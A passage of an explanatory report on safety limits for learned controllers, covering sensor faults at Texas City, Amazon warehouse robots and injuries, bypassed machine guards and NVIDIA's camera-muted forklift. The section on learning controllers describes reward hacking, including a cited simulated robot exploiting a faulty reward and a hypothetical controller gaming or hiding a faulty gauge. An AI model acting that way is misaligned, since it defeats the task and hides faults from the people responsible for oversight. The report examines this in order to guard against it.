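Measurement error is harder to handle in robots than in tanks because the right command may depend on the quantity that is uncertain. If a robot may be on either side of an obstacle's centre line, steering left is correct for some of its possible positions and steering right for others. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that filters that search for one command that is safe in every possible position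 tend to make the robot hesitate or get stuck. Filters that use the estimated position and add a margin keep the robot moving, but tend to allow more collisions as the error grows.

Rober and colleagues designed a compromise filter that assumes the worst case only for the part of the motion that the command does not affect. After choosing a command, the software can check whether that command is safe for every position within the error bound. They then trained a neural network to imitate the filter and adjusted the network to be less cautious. The network is faster but has no formal guarantee.

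They tested the network on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm to its position estimate. The robot stayed clear of the obstacles in all 10 runs with the learned filter, compared with 7 of 10 with a standard barrier function.

Ten runs per filter is a small sample. If the two filters were equally safe and three of the 20 runs failed, all three failures would occur with the standard filter about one time in ten. The team's simulations add evidence that the difference is real. In 1,000 simulated drone flights at a high noise setting, 17.7% ended unsafely with the standard filter and none did with either of the new ones.

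The bigger limitation is that the team knew the errors in advance. They had measured the robot's drift in earlier runs and chosen the sideways error themselves, so they set the filter's allowance to cover both. Plant staff who do not know that a gauge is faulty would not know what allowance to set.

### Second sensors and their shared faults

A second sensor can reveal an error that nobody expected. After the accident, the CSB recommended that BP equip its distillation towers with multiple level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling.

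The Texas City tower already had three devices, however: the transmitter, the independent switch and a sight glass, a window through which workers could see the level. The glass had been too dirty to read for years. The switch had worn, misaligned parts, and maintenance records marked repairs as complete that workers said they had never finished. Leaking valves had blocked repairs to all three instruments, because technicians had to close those valves to isolate an instrument from the process before removing it. Workers replaced the valves for the transmitter and the sight glass during the shutdown, but supervisors postponed the transmitter's repair until after the start-up.

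Tests can also give false reassurance. The drum that received the overflow had its own high-level alarm, which technicians tested every six months by pushing up its float with a rod. The float had a hole in it, probably from before the accident, and had filled with liquid, so it could not float properly. The rod still lifted it and set off the alarm. Raising the liquid level, as the manufacturer recommended, would have tested whether the float worked.

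If two gauges on the tank show 3.7 m and 4.0 m, the software can detect a fault but cannot identify which gauge is wrong. With three gauges, it can take the middle value, so readings of 3.7, 4.0 and 4.0 m give 4.0 m. But if two gauges share a fault and both read 3.7 m, the middle value is wrong too. Sensors that work on different principles reduce this risk. A change in the liquid's density affects every gauge that relies on buoyancy, but has little effect on a radar gauge, which times an echo from the surface.

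Software can also use other sensors' readings to estimate what a suspect sensor should show, though *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that this requires redundant sensing. Two sensors may also disagree when neither is faulty. In the home-heating trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learned controller used the temperature of the air returning to the heating and cooling unit, while the thermostat used its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often switched the equipment off earlier than the controller expected, which biased the data the controller was learning from.

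### Checks against mass and energy balances

Liquid that enters a vessel and does not leave must still be inside, so flow meters can be used to check a level gauge. At Texas City, 20,000 barrels a day flowing into a tower 3.8 m across would raise the level by about 11.6 m an hour. The outflow meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day with the valve closed, but even with that outflow the level should have risen by about 9 m an hour. A computer comparing this expected rise with the level gauge's falling reading could have raised an alarm within minutes.

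The control system displayed the inflow and the outflow on different screens and did not calculate the balance between them. British regulators had recommended displays that show this balance after an explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven in 1994, and the CSB made the same recommendation to BP.

A mass balance is much worse at finding small errors. It predicts only changes in level, so it cannot reveal a constant bias. If 1 m³ enters the closed tank, a gauge that always reads 0.3 m low will still show the correct rise of half a metre. Slow drift is also hard to detect. A drift of 1 cm a week corresponds to 0.02 m³ of liquid, while about 10,000 m³ flows through the tank in that time, so the flow meters would have to be accurate to two parts in a million to reveal it. Comparing the gauge with a dipstick is cheaper and works better.

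An energy balance works similarly. A heater delivering 210 kW to water flowing at 10 kg per second should warm it by 5 °C. If the thermometers show a rise of 4 °C, an instrument is wrong or heat is escaping. Some checks only require one reading to be higher than another. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) describes rules for building ventilation, including one that air leaving a cooling coil should be colder than the air entering it.

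Such rules catch large faults, but statistical checks can miss subtle ones. In *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), a standard method that learns how sensors normally vary together flagged only 7.36% of 1,032 samples in which one thermometer was off by about 1 °C. The method had to cover several operating conditions at once, which made its range of normal variation too broad.

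Feedback makes sensor faults even harder to detect. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) explains that a controller that doesn't account for a sensor fault brings the measured value to the setpoint and leaves the true value wrong. The trend on the screen then looks perfect. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback reduces a fault's visible effects.

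### Prediction intervals and changing data

Engineers who have no worst-case bound can estimate one from past errors. A popular method, conformal prediction, does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. Suppose a technician compares a tank's gauge with a dipstick 99 times, subtracts the gauge reading from the true level each time, and sorts the differences. If the 95th smallest is 4 cm, the next difference will be at most 4 cm with at least 95% probability.

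The differences must be exchangeable, which means the order in which they occurred carries no information. Drift breaks this assumption. If the original differences ranged from −4 to +6 cm and the gauge then drifts down by 10 cm, the new differences will range from +6 to +16 cm. An allowance of 4 cm should be enough at least 95% of the time, but it is now always too small.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) describes exchangeability as difficult to verify and often violated in practice. Repairs for this involve tradeoffs. In image-classification tests, the method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovered some of the lost reliability by producing wider sets of possible answers. For a tank, the equivalent would be a larger margin.

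The controller can also cause the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating a safety margin changes how the controllers behave, which may change the errors and invalidate the guarantee. For example, if a new margin lets the tank run fuller, the tank will spend more time at levels where the technician made few comparisons.

Some sensors need less attention than this. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation in 20 building zones and compared a controller that used faulty carbon dioxide sensors with one that used the true values. With eight times the normal drift, the two made different decisions 7% of the time, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly differed. The building was synthetic, and the results were averages over many zones and days.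 They support accepting cheap sensors for comfort control, but provide little evidence about sensors on a vessel that must never overflow.

### What changes when the controller learns

A learned controller may compensate for a faulty sensor without anyone intending it to, as BCOOLER did with a chiller's thermometer. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a heating and cooling controller that remembers how a building has recently responded and uses this to infer properties it cannot measure. By analogy, a similar controller could plausibly infer a gauge's bias, but it would need some other evidence of the true value. If the gauge is the only source of information about the tank's level, the controller cannot learn that the gauge reads 0.3 m low.

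A controller could also exploit the error. If a plant has two identical tanks and one gauge reads low, an optimiser allocating storage will favour that tank because it appears to have more room, unlike a fixed rule that fills both equally.

Simulations show that learning can produce much stranger behaviour. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) gave a simulated four-legged robot extra reward when it ran fast and hit the ground hard. This imitated an accelerometer that overstates speed when impacts overload it. A standard learning algorithm pursued the bonus and did worse at its real task than one trained on the correct reward. Their method avoided this. Before learning from a surprising experience, the software predicts whether doing so would make its behaviour worse by its current standards. The method needs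 initial data in which the controller has not exploited the fault.

The researchers built the fault into the reward, so the experiment does not show how often a controller could exploit faults in real instruments. The Texas City transmitter could have been exploited this way, because once liquid covered it, heating the tower lowered the reading. A learned controller penalized for high readings might have discovered that adding heat reduced the penalty, even though heat finally made the tower overflow. This scenario is hypothetical, but the physics comes from CSB's test results.

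Compensation might also hide a fault from the people who would repair it. Staff often discover a bad thermometer because rooms are cold or a product is off specification. If the controller corrects for the error, the complaints stop and nobody calls a technician, but the thermometer keeps drifting. No field measurements support this argument either, though people have hidden problems in a similar way. The Texas City operators overfilled the tower to cope with swings in its level. Engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they did not know about the overfilling, even though the computer had recorded every start-up.

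A plant can reduce the risk by calibrating instruments on fixed dates, even if no one has reported a fault. It can also keep one gauge out of the controller's inputs and training data and use it only to check the others. The controller then cannot learn to correct for that gauge or exploit its errors. If the gap between that gauge's readings and those of the controller's own gauge grows, staff know that one of the two needs attention.

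## Warehouse robots and the people beside them: Amazon

The most obvious limit on a warehouse robot is that it must not hit anyone. Engineers can enforce it even when learned software decides where the robots go. But it prevents only injuries from collisions, and robots also change the work of the people beside them.

Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees. Scott Dresser, who runs its robotics business, said in October 2026 that most of the robots move goods and only a few thousand are arms that handle products or parcels, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The company expects to more than double the number of arms this year. The robots work in more than 300 buildings, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*.

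### Traffic on a robot-only floor

Many Amazon warehouses store products in tall fabric shelving units called pods. A low, wheeled robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the floor, where a person or a robotic arm puts items in or takes them out. The floor is a network of marked points, and at each point a robot can drive on, turn, load, unload or wait. With hundreds of robots on one floor, queues and deadlocks form.

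Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four neural networks that forecast this traffic. They learned from records of real robots' movements, about 5 million robot-hours for the most accurate one. Each network predicts what the robots will do next, then bases its next prediction on that one. Amazon's researchers ran these forecasts 60 seconds ahead for seven warehouse floors left out of the training data.

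The best network's paths were 8.7 m from the real ones on average, even after the comparison allowed for differences in timing. The worst network, which treated the floor as an image, was off by 25 m, and its paths sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next.

Forecasts of congestion were better. The researchers measured the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

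(actual time − time with no other robots in the way) / actual time

If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, the share of time lost to congestion is 20%. The best network had a relative error of 3.4%, so it would forecast between 19.3% and 20.7%. The image-based network's error was 187%, which would turn 20% into 57%. The best network could help a planner anticipate queues, but an error of 8.7 m is far too large for preventing collisions.

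In the simulation, a fixed rule outside the network does that job. Before a robot moves, it must reserve every point it will pass through, and it waits if another robot has already reserved one. This action constraint holds however bad the network's prediction is. The paper describes a similar tie-breaking step as mirroring the live controller, so the real floors presumably have a comparable rule.

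Amazon announced in June 2025 that DeepFleet "will improve" the fleet's travel efficiency by 10%, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). The paper, published two months later, tests only forecasts and describes the warehouse applications as still in development, so the 10% is better read as a target than as a measured result. The networks also learned to imitate existing traffic, so improving on it takes a further step, such as forecasting congestion under several possible plans and choosing the best plan.

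In June 2026 Amazon also unveiled a mobile robot that uses learned software to respond to conversational instructions, as BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports. A misunderstood instruction could send such a robot to the wrong place, but a separate reservation check would still stop it from driving into an occupied space.

### Colliding robots and a fire at Ocado

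A reservation rule prevents collisions only if every robot is at its recorded position and stops on command. If a robot reports that it is at one point but has slid halfway to the next, the software may reserve that next point for another robot. The two can then collide even though the software's records show no breach of the rule.

On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots run on a grid above the stored goods. Ocado said the fire "appears to have been caused by the collision of three bots", according to Logistics Manager. *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (Logistics Matters, 2021) reports that the fire brigade called the cause unclear at that stage, so the attribution rests on the company's account. A mechanical fault or an ordinary software error could have caused the collision, so it is not evidence against learned controllers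 in particular.

Nobody was hurt, but about 800 staff had to leave the building. Around 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Retail Insight Network reports that Ocado put the damage at less than 1% of the grid. On 26 July, Ocado Group (2021) said that robots were working on the grid again and its first orders had gone out the week before. An earlier fire, which began with an electrical fault, destroyed Ocado's whole Andover warehouse in 2019, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*.

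A collision on a robot-only floor can endanger people as well as damage machines, even when a barrier keeps people away from the robots. At Erith the barrier kept them apart, but 800 people still needed alarms and an evacuation to protect them from the smoke and flames. Large fleets also make rare events common. If each robot collided with another once in a million hours of operation, 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would have a collision every 50 days, and a million robots would have 20 collisions a day.

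### Arms that sort, stow and pick

Amazon's arms have a harder job than its mobile robots because they handle products of nearly every shape. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes Robin, an arm that lifts parcels out of a pile with eight suction cups. A learned model ranks possible grips by their chance of success. Picks using this model succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for the best conventional method, or about 16,500 fewer failures in a little over a million attempts, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

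*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that places items into the crowded bins of a pod. One device pulls aside the elastic bands that hold the contents in place. The main arm pushes the contents over with a thin metal plank and feeds the new item into the gap. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243.

The software chooses which item to put where, and by which movement. In its learned version, it prefers the choice with the highest expected stowing rate:

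p · (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) · N / (T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items stowed so far in time T, p is the predicted chance of success, and t₁ and t₀ are the predicted times for a success and a failure. In a randomised test, the system stowed 326 items an hour with this method, compared with 308 using fixed estimates of risk. To gather training data, the system relaxes its safety margins for fit or picks a movement at random up to 5% of the time. BCOOLER, by contrast, explored only actions that satisfied its limits.

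Hudson and colleagues had people check the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. The robot stowed 85.9% of the items correctly. In 9.3% of attempts it failed but kept hold of the item, so it could try again later. The other 4.8% were defects, in which the robot dropped an item on the floor (3.8%), damaged one (0.2%) or left some other problem, such as an item sticking out of its bin (0.8%). At 224 successful stows an hour, each robot would drop about ten items an hour.

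In the rate formula, a drop differs from other failures only in the time it takes. A failed direct insertion took 18.2 seconds on average if the robot kept hold of the item and 10.2 seconds if it caused a defect. By this measure alone, a failure that drops the item reduces the rate less than one that doesn't. Other parts of the system guard against drops, for example by sensing whether the gap is wide enough before the robot lets go.

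In 4.8% of stows, the elastic bands did not open fully, and an item could catch on them and shoot back out. These stows produced 19% of the drops. The robot continued with the insertion anyway because 60% of these attempts succeeded and the insertion took only a few more seconds. Hudson and colleagues say this must change as the system grows, and they were developing a model to determine when the robot should stop.

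A related robot, Vulcan Pick, takes items out of pods. Park, Kulick and colleagues report in *Vulcan Pick* that it handled more than 12,000 customer orders in six months with over 90% success. Software examines photographs of each bin in advance and sends difficult items to people. According to 虎嗅网, the robot succeeded in 4,690 (90.9%) of the 5,157 extractions it attempted between January and March 2025. But it had already passed 19.4% of its requests to people because it could not plan a movement. If it attempted all the others, it completed about 73% of the requests it received. After each failure, the whole pod may have to cross the floor again to a station with a person.

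Amazon expects to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. It introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms, in October 2025 but was no longer using it by February 2026, according to an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

Both pod-handling robots limit the force they apply. In an Amazon article, Aaron Parness, who directs applied science there, says that when older industrial robots hit something unexpected, they either made an emergency stop or smashed through it. Vulcan can feel the contact and adjust. Hudson, Park and their colleagues describe the force limits as preventing damage to products and equipment. A limit meant to protect people would need a threshold based on what injures them, and a sensor and circuit that meet functional safety requirements.

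### Letting people onto the floor

Most of the mobile robots work behind fences, which Amazon says enclose the areas where robots such as Titan follow markers on the floor. A fence is a very reliable constraint as long as nobody needs to cross it, but people have to go in to retrieve fallen products or clear a traffic jam.

According to element14, workers used to mark the cells where they would be so that the planning software could route robots around them. This protects workers only if they mark the right cells and stay inside them. Amazon then introduced an electronic vest, a belt with braces that signals the wearer's position. It makes the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change their routes. By October 2019, the vest was in use at more than 25 sites, according to ISHN (2019). A worker told Fortune (2019) that it was "a little nerve-racking at first" to hear robots moving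 out of sight.

The vest moves with its wearer, so it avoids the problem of stale markings. But if the battery dies, or someone enters without the vest, the robots receive no signal, just as they would if the floor were empty. The robots' own obstacle detection provides a second layer of protection in these cases. An interlocked gate adds another by stopping every robot in a zone when it opens and letting them restart only after someone confirms that the zone is clear.

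Proteus, a newer mobile robot, works outside the fences. According to Silicon Republic, it shines a green light on the floor ahead and stops if a person steps into it. The light cannot detect people, so a robot of this type needs sensors reliable enough to protect them. Engineers usually choose a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If anything enters a preset zone, the scanner triggers a stop through circuits designed so that most faults also cause a stop. The scanner needs no neural network because it does not have to recognise a person.

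Where people and machines have to work so closely that contact is likely, engineers instead limit the machine's speed and force so that a touch does not injure anyone. This works better for a light arm than for a robot carrying a full pod.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

The size of the scanner's zone follows from a simple rule. A robot must start to stop while the person is still far enough away that the two cannot meet before it is at rest. Robot safety standards calculate the required distance in this form:

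distance = vₚ · (tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ · tᵣ + b + c

where vₚ is the person's speed and vᵣ the robot's, tᵣ is the time the robot needs to react, tₛ is the time it needs to stop once it brakes, b is its braking distance, and c stands for allowances.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 2 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.4 m:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 2 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4 m

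The person covers 0.8 m, and the robot covers 0.2 m before the brakes act and 0.4 m afterwards, which makes 1.4 m in total. The zone also needs allowances for errors in the scanner's measurements and for an outstretched arm that the beam passes under. If these add up to 0.3 m, the zone must reach 1.7 m.

The required distance depends heavily on the robot's braking and speed. If a heavy load halves the robot's deceleration, it needs 0.8 seconds and 0.8 m to stop, and the distance before allowances rises from 1.4 to 2.4 m. At 1 m/s with the original braking, the robot stops in 0.2 seconds over 0.1 m, and the required distance is only 0.7 m. A robot should therefore slow down before a blind corner, where its scanner may not detect someone until they are 1 m away.

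The rule is a state constraint, but the prediction behind it requires only a few numbers that engineers can measure or estimate conservatively, and it doesn't depend on why the robot is moving. Amazon could therefore retrain its traffic software every night without recalculating the distance, as long as the robots' speeds, loads and brakes stayed within the tested range.

The rule may fail when someone moves faster than the assumed walking speed. A robot would need to start braking 2.1 m from a person running at 3 m/s, so one that starts at 1.4 m could still be moving when they meet. The rule also assumes that a stopped robot is safe, which is true of a machine on wheels but not of one balancing on two legs.

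### Injuries at robotic and conventional warehouses

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2023), Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran examined injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They found that robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. *ILR Review* published the study in April 2025, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026).

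George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) defines severe injuries as those that make people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. It defines non-severe injuries as mostly sprains, strains and problems from repeated movements, which often lead to lighter duties but no time off. It also credits the robots with taking over heavy lifting and long walks.

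Under the study's percentages, total injuries rise if a conventional warehouse starts with more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. If it has 6 severe and 2 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the total would fall from 8 to about 7.1. With 4 of each, it would rise from 8 to about 9.5.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at the company's other sites, OnLabor reports. Company records for 2016 to 2019, obtained by the news organisation Reveal, also showed that serious injuries were more common at sites with robots, according to the coalition's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*.

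The results may conflict partly because the two sources define serious injuries differently. If the coalition counted light-duty cases as serious, its total would include injuries that Burtch and his colleagues call non-severe. That alone would reconcile the results only if about 80% of the serious injuries at conventional sites were light-duty cases, which seems high. The coalition also simply compared two groups of buildings, which may differ in size, age, products and staff turnover as well as in robots. The academic study is probably the better guide to the effect of robots, though it too reports an association, not an experimental result.

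Official findings concern Amazon's warehouses more generally. According to Fortune (2025), a Senate investigation led by Bernie Sanders found in 2024 that injuries there were nearly twice as frequent as the industry average. Federal and state safety regulators had repeatedly cited the company, according to a letter to Amazon's chief executive that the Senate HELP Committee published with its report. The letter alleges that the layout of workstations and the pace of work harm employees.

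Amazon rejected the findings. InternetUA reports that the company calls such conclusions flawed and based on old data, and says that since 2019 its worldwide rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43% and its rate of injuries leading to lost working time by 70%. These are large improvements, but the figures cover all of Amazon's sites, so the robots' contribution can't be determined from them. Milder injuries may also have declined more slowly. If half the recorded incidents in 2019 led to lost working time, the rate for the other half has fallen by only 16%.

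### Work pace as a missing constraint

One explanation for the study's pattern is that the robots stayed within their collision limits while harm shifted to a source that no limit covered. Workers who used to walk between shelves now stand at a station while robots bring them one pod after another, so they lose the short rests and changes of posture that came with walking.

Workers' accounts support this. In the online posts that Burtch and his colleagues analysed, people at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items as at conventional sites. Going from 100 to 300 items an hour means reaching into a shelf every 12 seconds instead of every 36. George Mason University also reports that non-severe injuries rose most during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, when the pace increases but the robots and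 fences stay much the same. However, those periods also bring longer hours and new staff, which could cause injuries on their own.

The stowing robot could reduce one hazard while adding to another. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows of the pods, people would no longer need stepladders and would stow 4.5% more items an hour. Fewer people would fall, but everyone would spend more of the shift repeating the same movement at the same height. The 4.5% increase is small, though, compared with the two- or threefold differences in the workers' posts.

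A change in record-keeping could produce a similar pattern. If robotic sites moved injured workers to light duties more readily instead of sending them home, some severe cases would be recorded as non-severe even though the injuries were the same. This would not change the total number of injuries, so it cannot be the whole explanation if the total rose. The injury figures also do not separate collisions from other causes. The fall in severe injuries suggests that robots were not often hitting people, but a count of collisions and near misses would be much better evidence that the limits held.

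A limit on pace would be easy to write. The software that assigns work could send at most 250 items an hour to any station, an action constraint that needs only a counter. Choosing the number is harder, because 250 bags of dog food strain the body more than 250 pairs of socks, and the effects may take months to appear. A better limit would account for weight, height and time since the last break.

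Lost output is another obstacle. A robot that stops for a pedestrian loses a few seconds, but capping a station at 250 items an hour when it could handle 300 cuts its output by a sixth throughout every shift. The engineers who set the robots' stopping distances usually have no authority over the hourly target, because the managers responsible for output set it. Amazon could test how much the pace matters by lowering the target at some robotic sites, without changing the robots, and comparing reports of pain as well as injuries with those at sites that keep the current target.

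## Turning protection off: bypassed guards and a forklift supervised by cameras

Pressure for output also leads people to switch protection off. The most detailed figures come from Germany's accident insurers, which inspect workplaces and pay for injuries. The figures cover ordinary machines, such as presses and lathes, without learned controllers.

### Bypassed guards in German factories

For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from safety specialists and the insurers' inspectors. Most respondents dealt with metalworking firms. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed just under 37% of the protective devices on machines, either permanently or temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

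The team also collected details of 202 machines on which inspectors had found a bypass or heard about one from staff. On many machines, closing the door pushes a metal key into a switch. Often someone had detached the key from the door and left it in the switch, so that the machine ran with the door open. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and respondents said that workers could quickly undo more than 90% of them, which makes them easier to hide when an inspector arrives. Most of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old technology was not the main cause.

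About a quarter of the operators said the bypass made work faster or more productive, and about as many said it gave them a better view of the process. On roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where people had bypassed the protection for setup or automatic production, there was no safe way to do the job with it on.

When people bypassed a device for a particular task, they left it off during normal production in 69% of cases. Most of them saw little danger in this. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that operators who have often worked this way without an accident come to believe it is safe. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents, though the bypass did not necessarily cause all of them.

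A newer survey by the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), covers all industries. DGUV questioned 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. The respondents estimated that 27.2% of all machines had a bypassed safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. For wood and metal companies, the estimate was 39.6%.

The newer survey's 39.6% isn't directly comparable with the 37% of 2006, because the older survey counted devices and the newer one counted machines. A machine with four guards counts as bypassed if someone has disabled one of them, so 39.6% of machines could mean a much smaller share of devices. More than half the respondents (57.3%) believed bypassing had become rarer over the previous ten years.

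Neither survey tested a remedy, but DGUV found that where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents reported it on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Respondents were also about twice as likely to report that a bypass had caused an accident where managers tolerated the practice (36.8% against 17.9%). Company size may explain some of the difference, because small firms had both more tolerant managers and more bypassed machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a summary by a French occupational-safety body, puts injuries from bypassed devices in Germany at about 10,000 a year, but this too appears to rest on experts' estimates.

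DGUV asked respondents what would help most, and 72.4% chose "intelligent safeguards", such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, while 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) recommends removing the incentive to bypass guards by designing machines that people can set up and clear of faults safely.

### How muting differs from a bypass

People bypass a protective function when they disable it, with or without permission. Muting is a planned suspension of the function that starts and ends automatically. For example, a packing machine may have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them. Finished pallets have to pass through the beams, so sensors on the conveyor recognise a pallet and mute the curtain until the pallet has gone through.

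Muting ends automatically, which matters when people leave 69% of task-specific bypasses in place. But the safety of muting depends on the condition that triggers it. If a person standing on the conveyor can trigger the pallet sensors, the curtain lets the person through.

### A forklift that works inside trailers

Autonomous forklifts that load lorry trailers face a similar conflict between protection and output. According to NVIDIA, the forklifts' onboard sensors mistake trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklifts slow to a crawl or stop. In 2026 NVIDIA published a design that uses cameras fixed to the building to decide when a forklift can safely work with its onboard protection muted.

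The rule in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* is short. The software mutes the protection only if

forklift in trailer AND people in trailer = 0 AND nobody in the restricted zone

and otherwise commands full protection. The difficult part is finding out whether these conditions are true.

**Detection.** A neural network called RT-DETR finds people and forklifts in the camera images, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Engineers mark a restricted zone near the trailer gate and a virtual line, or tripwire, across the entrance. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, tripwires help infer who is in places the cameras cannot fully see. The software adds one to its count when a person crosses the line into the trailer and subtracts one when a person comes out.

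A counting error can last much longer than an error in the zone. If the network misses someone in the zone, it may detect them a moment later. But if two workers enter the trailer side by side and the network detects only one, the count is 1, and it returns to 0 when one of them leaves. If the forklift then drives in and the zone is clear, the software mutes its protection while the other worker is still inside.

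The input monitor is a separate program that checks whether the camera images are good enough to use. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes how it learns each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour during installation, then looks for departures from them. It can detect a fogged lens, a blocked view or a lighting fault. At start-up, it treats every camera as untrustworthy until that camera has delivered a run of healthy images.

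The monitor checks the image, not the network's output, so it reports no fault if the network misses a crouching worker in a sharp, well-lit image. It also ignores brief faults to avoid switching back and forth, but a person can cross a tripwire in about a second.

**Event fusion.** The next program combines reports from several cameras, passes on those that reach a high confidence threshold and discards those that arrive late. The rule for combining reports affects how many people the system misses. Suppose two cameras watch the tripwire and each independently misses one person in 100. The system misses one person in 10,000 if a report from either camera is enough, but about one in 50 if both have to agree.

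Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, which would stop the forklift unnecessarily, but it makes the system far more likely to miss a person. NVIDIA leaves this choice to the companies that install the system by letting them change the fusion rules. The figure of one in 10,000 is also optimistic if the same network analyses both images, because a network that fails to recognise a posture from one angle may fail from the other too.

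According to the guide, programmers should discard reports from a camera that the monitor flags as untrustworthy. This is sensible for a report that someone has left the trailer, but risky for a report that someone has entered. According to NVIDIA's announcement, full protection returns when camera conditions degrade, but the guide's list of faults that lock full protection on includes the failure of all sensors and not the failure of one. An installer should therefore test what happens when a single camera fogs over.

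A state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, applies the muting rule. It can run on a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power supply and clock, isolated from the processors that run the neural network. (Agility is adopting the same hardware for its humanoid robot Digit.) This isolation protects the muting decision from a crash in the AI software but not from a wrong count of people, because the state machine has no other information about who is in the trailer.

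When a worker steps into the restricted zone, the state machine reactivates the forklift's onboard protection. Each program in the chain adds delay. If the delays total one second, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s and a forklift reversing towards them at 2 m/s come 3.6 m closer before the onboard scanner is active again. The forklift also needs its ordinary stopping distance after that, so the zone has to be large enough for both distances.

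Some faults, such as lost communication or out-of-date decisions, lock the system into full protection. The programs check their connection by sending a signal every two seconds. A related NVIDIA example declares a failure by default after ten missed signals, or about 20 seconds. A worker could walk 32 m in that time. A separate time limit on old decisions may act sooner, but an installer has to check both settings.

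The lock stays on until someone requests a release and all the faults have cleared. The software then resets its internal state. If that sets the count to zero, anyone still in the trailer is no longer counted, so staff should look inside before requesting a release. NVIDIA's sample program for the forklift's side of the connection automatically sends one release request when it starts, which would skip this check.

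### What the inspection covered

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, inspected the forklift application as a "safety concept". Such an inspection can find a missing safeguard or an unsafe response to a fault, but it can't establish how often the network fails to detect a worker in winter clothing or behind a stack of pallets at a real loading dock.

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* lists the forklift under applications that are "working today", but also calls it a safety concept. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't name a warehouse that uses it or report how often the system fails to detect people. The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.2.1 call the software early access and warn against using some features in production. NVIDIA has tested the full chain with simulated cameras, forklifts and people. Simulation is a safe way to find logical errors, but it provides weaker evidence of how well detection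 works in a real building.

NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* adds that the company designed and validated the application for a single forklift. If several forklifts enter the monitored area, the software may not match its commands to the right one. In the worst case, it could mute the protection on a forklift working among people.

### A rule with a learned exception

The forklift's original rule was "stop near obstacles". With muting, it becomes "stop near obstacles unless the area is judged empty".

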